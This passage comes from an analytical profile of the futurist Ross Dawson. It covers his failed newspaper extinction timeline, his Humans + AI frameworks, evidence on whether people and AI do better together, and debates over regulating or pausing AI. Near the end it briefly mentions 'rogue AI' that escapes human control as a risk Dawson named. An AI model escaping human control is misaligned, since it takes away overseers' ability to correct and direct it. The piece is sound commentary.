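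His main defence was that people had misread the chart. He said it was about news on paper, not journalism or the companies that produce it, and that he had meant it to provoke publishers into acting. The notes on the second page support both points. According to them, news on paper would survive in other forms, and the aim was to "stimulate useful strategic conversations".

But the publicity encouraged the misreading. In August, Dawson posted a correction under Mumbrella's article *Australian newspapers 'will stop printing by 2022'*, saying he had only called newspapers "as we know them" irrelevant. Mumbrella replied by quoting the headline of the press release about his forecast: "Death of newspapers by 2022, says leading media futurist". The publishers' association issued the release, so Dawson may not have written the headline, but he chose the word "extinction" for his own chart about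 two months later.

The provocation had some effect. Earl Wilkinson, who ran an international association of news publishers, suggested that managers work backwards from the date for their country, asking what they would have to change by then to keep paying for the same level of journalism. Dawson says he has heard of many boards that used the timeline to create urgency. He also heard that managers at a South African media company had used it to justify doing nothing, because the date for South African cities was 2037.

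### The review and the missing revision

In December 2017 Dawson reviewed the timeline under a subtitle that began "What We Got Wrong". He wrote that the American forecast was "definitely wrong" and that the forecasts for the other countries near the top of the list would almost certainly be wrong too. (He named Britain and Ireland as the two countries forecast for 2019, but the chart lists Britain and Iceland for that year and Ireland for 2027.) He thought the dates for the next group, including Australia, might still hold.

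He also concluded that many of the later dates were too late. Newspaper advertising in China had reportedly fallen by 40% in a year, and by 2014 he was saying that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would reach the threshold before 2028 and 2034 respectively. Together these corrections are more damaging than he acknowledged, because one of the chart's main purposes was to show how much countries differ. If the early dates were too early and the late ones too late, countries differ less than the chart shows.

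Dawson seems never to have published a revised timeline. In 2015, McMullan reported in *Creator of “Newspaper Extinction Timeline” lays out industry’s optimistic future* that Dawson would update the dates later that year. In the 2017 review, Dawson said he had never found the time and promised a revision in 2018 if it would be useful to the industry. In July 2026, his page *newspaper extinction timeline* still had the notes from 2010.

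### Predictions as credentials

Dawson often says that he does not believe in predictions. In *Why predictions are dangerous and organizations must be well networked*, he quotes his 2013 comment to the *Australian Financial Review*'s magazine that a prediction can have "negative value" because it hides uncertainties and other possibilities. He had watched financial analysts do extensive research and then reduce it to a single number. He said that people who believed the number would probably be wrong, and that it was useless to anyone who did not.

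Three years earlier he had used almost the same reasoning to defend the timeline. In his post on the reactions to it, he argued that a specific date would force people either to prepare for it or to work out why they rejected it. Both arguments can be right, depending on what people do with the date. The South African company treated 2037 as a reason to stop thinking, but Wilkinson's exercise made managers think about what they would have to change.

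His view of predictions is harder to reconcile with the way he promotes himself. McMullan quotes him calling the timeline "one of the only predictions that I've made", although he had issued the six forecasts for 2016 a year before it. He told Brunswick Group that a futurist first needs credibility, and that having anticipated social media "helped". In *Looking back at what Living Networks got right 20 years ago*, he writes that his foresight in the book "significantly supported" his reputation for many years. If his successful predictions are evidence of his skill, the failed ones should count too. He has been unusually open about the American newspaper date, but the list of 31 includes only successes.

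## How AI became the centre of his work

Humans + AI, the latest entry on Dawson's list of successes, is based on a passage he wrote in 2002. He thought the debate at the time over whether computers would ever become more intelligent than humans missed the point, because "people are merging with machines" while the machines improve. "If machines take over the world, we will be those machines," he wrote.

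He meant this fairly literally, since he also counts the passage as a forecast of direct links between brains and computers. When he added the entry in 2023, he conceded that the interfaces for merging did not exist yet, but argued that Humans + AI expressed the same idea. The two match only loosely, because someone who asks a chatbot to check a business plan is using a separate tool and can stop using it afterwards.

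Another passage from *Living Networks* has held up better. Dawson described software agents that perform a task for a person, learn that person's preferences and improve with use. He valued them mainly as a way to keep customers, who would hesitate to leave an agent they had spent time training. People who have taught an AI assistant about their work now face the same problem when they think of switching to another.

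### Robots and jobs before ChatGPT

In the 2010s Dawson mostly discussed AI in connection with employment. In a 2014 post collected on his page *Jobs of the future*, he asked whether robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they create, a question he called important and uncertain. He spoke on the subject that year at a conference for young technology workers, using the examples of a self-driving Mercedes lorry and IBM's Watson, a computer system that suggested cancer diagnoses to doctors. In *A positive view on the future of human work*, he concluded, as he still does, that it is more useful to ask how people and machines can best work together than which jobs machines will take. Merrett's *Humans versus machines* reports that he also told the audience they "all must be ethicists".

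In 2018, AI was still one theme among many in Dawson's work. In *Vectors of Disruption*, Dawson (2018) named automation and online platforms as the two structural shifts that would matter most to the economy. He listed AI with robotics, big data and virtual reality as hyped technologies likely to have a massive effect.

In an undated speech, *How artificial intelligence can humanize work*, Dawson named deep expertise, creativity and relationships as three areas in which people "will always exceed machines". AI models now outperform most specialists on many questions in their own fields, so his claim about expertise is largely out of date. He is more careful in his current pitch to banks, *The Future of Financial Services*, where he promises to explain why experienced judgement becomes more valuable as machines grow more capable, which could be true even if the machines have more knowledge.

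### From overload to Humans + AI

*Thriving on Overload* came out in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. In *HAI Launch episode*, Dawson (2025) recalled that he came up with the phrase "Humans plus AI" almost at once, because he felt he had to bring all his work together. He credited the idea to earlier thinkers, above all Doug Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who was writing about amplifying human intelligence in the 1960s.

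Dawson later renamed his podcast twice to match his focus on AI. It began as *Thriving on Overload*, and he first changed the name to *Amplifying Cognition* as a middle ground between the book and the new theme. He considered *Amplifying Humanity* but found it too diffuse. On 30 April 2025 he relaunched the show as *Humans + AI*, to cover individual skills, teams, company strategy, investment and the evolution of the species.

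He has built several other things around the name, including the Humans + AI Explorers Community, a membership group for people who use AI at work. Humans + AI offers members discussions, live events, case studies and three short courses, and Imaginize.World's *AI that aligns with human values and ethical principles* lists human agency, creativity and intellectual property among its themes. At one meeting in 2026, members showed one another a video production process and a set of autonomous agents. In an undated newsletter, Dawson put the membership at almost 800 after two years.

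On the page for *Building Humans + AI Organizations*, one of his main keynotes, Dawson calls himself "the recognized leader" of a global movement, though 800 people is a small number for a global movement, if a respectable one for a professional network. According to the same page, his podcast, *Humans + AI*, has ranked among the top management podcasts in 14 countries. A podcast statistics site lists 199 episodes but no recent chart positions, so the rankings may be old or may have been brief.

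Dawson's podcast biography calls Informivity a "Humans + AI startup" that he founded, but doesn't describe a product. In *Ross Dawson on Humans + AI Agentic Systems*, Dawson (2026) said he was spending his time outside client work on three ventures, and he did not name Informivity among them. Two were apps: Fractious, which turns executives' thinking about strategy into options and hypotheses, and Thought Weaver, which takes an individual through a series of thinking steps with AI. The third was a course for businesses on working in teams that include AI agents. Informivity may be the company behind the apps. In March 2026 he was still preparing both apps for beta testing and was about to try the course in a few organizations.

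### Passing work between people and agents

Much of this business depends on one-page frameworks, which Dawson has given away since his media summits. On 27 February 2025 he published one on organizing work around AI agents, a day after showing it at an event in Sydney. *Framework* (Dawson, 2025) begins with three ways agents create value. Agents can replace a person in a particular function (automation), share tasks with people according to who does each better (productivity), or help people do things they could not do before (augmentation).

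He then describes two basic ways to arrange the work. An insurer handling claims for water damage could use either.

In the **Human-AI Sandwich**, a person does the first and last steps. For example, a claims assessor asks the AI whether a pipe burst suddenly (covered) or had leaked for months (not covered). The AI reads the policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and drafts an assessment. The assessor notices that the draft omits a stain visible in an older photograph, corrects it and makes the decision.

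**AI with Humans-in-the-Loop** reverses the roles. The AI receives the claim, decides that the pipe burst and proposes to pay $4,200. It sends the proposal to the assessor, who approves it or objects. The AI then pays the customer or revises its decision.

Dawson's third and most advanced pattern is **dynamic orchestration**, in which the arrangement changes with conditions. After a hailstorm, a coordinating agent might send simple insurance claims through the loop pattern and doubtful ones to assessors for the sandwich pattern. A manager would supervise and change the sorting rule if too many mistakes got through.

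The reversal matters because the assessor no longer has to think about the claim before seeing an answer, as she does in the sandwich. In the loop she sees the answer first, and approving it is the easiest thing to do. If 400 proposals arrive each day and a proper check takes ten minutes, the insurer needs about nine assessors. If it employs three, each claim gets a little over three minutes, and the human approval may become a formality. Under Dawson's framework, the company decides how many assessors to employ.

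### Six levels for a whole organization

The second framework covers the whole company. Dawson, in *6 levels of Humans + AI in organizations, trust patterns*, says he created it while preparing keynotes for LinkedIn events in Sydney and Melbourne. On 21 October 2025, Dawson (2025), in *Ross Dawson on Levels of Humans + AI in Organizations*, went through the six levels with a company for each:

| Level | What changes | Dawson's example |
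|---|---|---|
| 1. Augmented individuals | Employees use AI to help them reason, create and work | Morgan Stanley's wealth advisers, who get AI analysis of clients' portfolios |
| 2. Human-AI hybrid teams | AI agents join teams, with clear roles | Schneider Electric, in its factories and offices |
| 3. Learning communities | AI tailors training and introduces colleagues who have faced the same problem | Siemens and its learning pathways |
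| 4. Fluid talent | The company splits jobs into tasks, and AI matches people to them | Unilever's FLEX programme of temporary assignments |
| 5. Evolutionary enterprise | The company keeps changing its structure as people and AI spot changes outside | Maersk, which grew from shipping into data-based logistics |
| 6. Ecosystem value co-creation | Separate companies learn together | MELLODDY, a consortium of drug companies |

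MELLODDY is the clearest example of what a level could mean in practice. Drug companies want to learn from one another's experiments but will not reveal their compounds, so each company trained a shared model on its own data and passed on what the model had learned without passing on the data. This is the value across company boundaries that Dawson wrote about in *Living Networks*.

Other examples are weaker. Dawson says that Unilever's assignments, which last about six weeks, are more traditional, and Maersk's change of business had many causes besides AI. Each company illustrates a single level, so the examples do not show that a company gains by working through all six. Dawson advises clients to find a starting point and add to it. In *Context in Cowork, what the best AI users do, human extension*, he recommends the framework for the first strategy meeting, when executives need to agree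 on where they stand, and it seems well suited to that. His priority is the second level, which he expects to be central to the next phase of AI in business, according to *Humans + AI teaming, Diyi Yang on levels of human agency*.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Both frameworks assume that combining people and AI is worthwhile. In *Future Job Prosperity*, Dawson (2024) made this claim as strongly as he ever has, writing that in "almost all domains" people and AI will get better results together than either would alone.

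A proper test of combining people with AI needs three groups: people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) at MIT collected 106 such experiments, which reported 370 results. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better". The combination did beat people working alone. A company that compared its staff before and after they got AI would therefore see an improvement, and might not learn that the AI would have done better without them.

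Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In the other, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could also tell when to rely on it. More generally, the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

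MIT Sloan also reports that the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the results involved creating anything. The experiments are old by AI standards, since Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and so most tested systems that simply recommended an answer. However, better AI does not necessarily strengthen Dawson's claim. Generative models have made creative collaboration easier, but they also outperform people at many more tasks, and in such cases the combination tended to do worse than AI alone. In 2026 Dawson's newsletter reported an MIT study of more than 17,000 outputs from 40 models, in which AI alone did 50% of text-based tasks acceptably in 2024 and 65% in 2025.

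Dawson prefers a newer experiment by Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins and Sinan Aral of MIT. In the March 2026 episode, he said that more than 2,300 participants made advertisements, some with a human partner and some with an AI agent. The human-AI teams worked faster and finished more. Their work was generally good, though some of their images were worse and their advertisements became more alike. This is good evidence that an AI agent can be a more productive teammate than a second person. But Dawson did not describe a group in which AI worked alone, so the experiment does not show whether the people improved on what the AI would have made without them.

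How people divide the work also matters. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) gave every participant the same task and tools, with no instructions about how to collaborate. Some participants handed the sub-tasks to AI, accepted the results with few or no changes, and quickly produced polished work that lacked depth. The researchers sort collaborations by who chooses what to do and who works out how to do it, which is close to Dawson's distinction between the sandwich and the loop.

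Dawson would avoid the sameness of the advertisements by having people write down their ideas before the AI can narrow them. His guest Davide Dell'Anna of Utrecht University offered a more general defence in an episode released on 24 February (Dawson, 2026). Dell'Anna defined "hybrid intelligence" as a team that does better than people or AI alone, and called it the ultimate goal. People can supply context that the AI lacks, such as that a user is about to give a lecture and has one minute to read the answer. Dawson said he might have said something very similar himself, and added that the human should frame the task.

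The MIT findings do not rule this out as a goal, since a team that does worse than its own AI has just not reached it yet. But Dawson's 2024 prediction covered nearly every field, and the evidence does not support one that broad. Another of his guests, the strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar, discussed experiments in which AI often matched or outperformed people at generating and judging business strategies. This is the kind of complex thinking that Dawson most wants people and AI to do together.

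He also holds AI to the standard he once set for consultants. In *AI for better understanding, building a Humans + AI brain*, he asks whether AI increases people's own understanding, which he considers more important than whether the machine understands anything. Some of the results he reports are discouraging. *Frontier models, AI Capabilities Spiral, cognitive prostheses, aligning agent work, and more* describes a Brown University professor who suspected heavy AI use and moved his final exam to pen and paper. Scores fell to roughly half the coursework marks. One class proves little, and exams are often harder than coursework, but a drop that large suggests many students had learned much less than their marks implied.

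### Is there a fixed amount of work?

If people and AI complement each other, AI need not mean fewer jobs. *Future Job Prosperity* gives 13 reasons for optimism, several of which rest on the idea that demand for human labour is not fixed. People have always found new things to want, and Dawson argues that faster change creates new jobs faster. His examples include AI auditors and prompt engineers, though prompt engineering has already dated as an example because writing prompts soon became more a skill that many jobs require than a job of its own.

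His most interesting argument uses comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should do whatever they are least bad at. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 20 counselling sessions, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. The AI could write 100 ÷ 20 = 5 contracts in the time it takes to give one session, while a person could write only one. More gets done if the AI writes the contracts and people do the counselling, although the AI is far faster at both.

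This guarantees people something to do, but not a decent wage. If an hour of computing costs $10, covers 20 counselling sessions, and anyone can buy more of it, each session costs 50 cents, and a human counsellor cannot charge more unless clients prefer a human. Dawson expects that many will, and that they will pay extra for human advisers, authors and waiters. He also notes that people currently use much less energy than AI for the same work, and that if this changes, governments may have to guarantee people the resources they need to compete. That is a large concession, because it means the market alone might not keep people employed.

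The last of the 13 arguments is the weakest. Dawson expects companies to support widely shared prosperity because they need customers with money to spend. But a company that halves its payroll keeps all the savings and loses only a tiny fraction of its sales, so each company has a reason to let others support that prosperity.

The economist Daniel Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, describes the same forces without assuming how they will turn out. Machines displace people from some tasks and raise the demand for their work at others, and whether there is more work or less depends on which effect is stronger. Dawson's arguments mostly concern the rise in demand.

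By mid-2026 he was paying more attention to the first. His newsletter featured an argument by Niam Yaraghi of Brookings, an American think tank, that companies profit from AI because experienced staff can judge its output, yet these companies are cutting the junior jobs in which people learn to do so. Dawson called this "the central human-capability design problem of the decade". In Don't Stop Us Now's *Strategy, AI & Human Judgement* (2025), he had proposed a remedy, which was to redesign entry-level jobs so that they benefit both the beginner and the business.

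### Risk, regulation and the question of stopping

Dawson gave his fullest answer on regulation in September 2024, when FuturePod asked where he stood on calls to slow or control AI. He placed himself "vaguely in the middle" and said the world absolutely needs regulation, but did not say which rules he wanted. The risks he named ranged from bias in today's models to job losses and possibly rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. On the relaunch episode in 2025, he also mentioned "conceivably existential risk". He was glad others were working on such dangers, but described his own mission as being as positive as possible.

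That division of labour is reasonable, but it also suits his business. *Future Job Prosperity* ends with a list of the services he sells to companies adopting AI. He does raise risks that those companies can act on. In the March 2026 episode he discussed research on AI agents that buy and sell for people. Better-educated users tended to get better results, and he warned that such agents could widen inequalities, though women also did better negotiating through agents than in person. When companies delegate decisions to agents, he wants a visible record of who authorized what.

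He was firmer in dismissing the idea of stopping AI. He told FuturePod that a halt would not be useful, because AI can help with problems such as climate change, and that it could never happen anyway, so the idea was "not really worth debating".

In 2026, leaders of the top AI companies began debating whether to pause or slow AI development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*. Leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a statement, reproduced in Jack Clark's newsletter, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

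None of this amounts to stopping. Dawson doubted that anyone could stop, and Hassabis's condition shows why, because each company waits for the others. But deliberate pacing falls between a halt and full speed, which is roughly the position Dawson took in 2024. A scenario planner would normally treat whether such pacing happens as a critical uncertainty and put it on one of the two lines.
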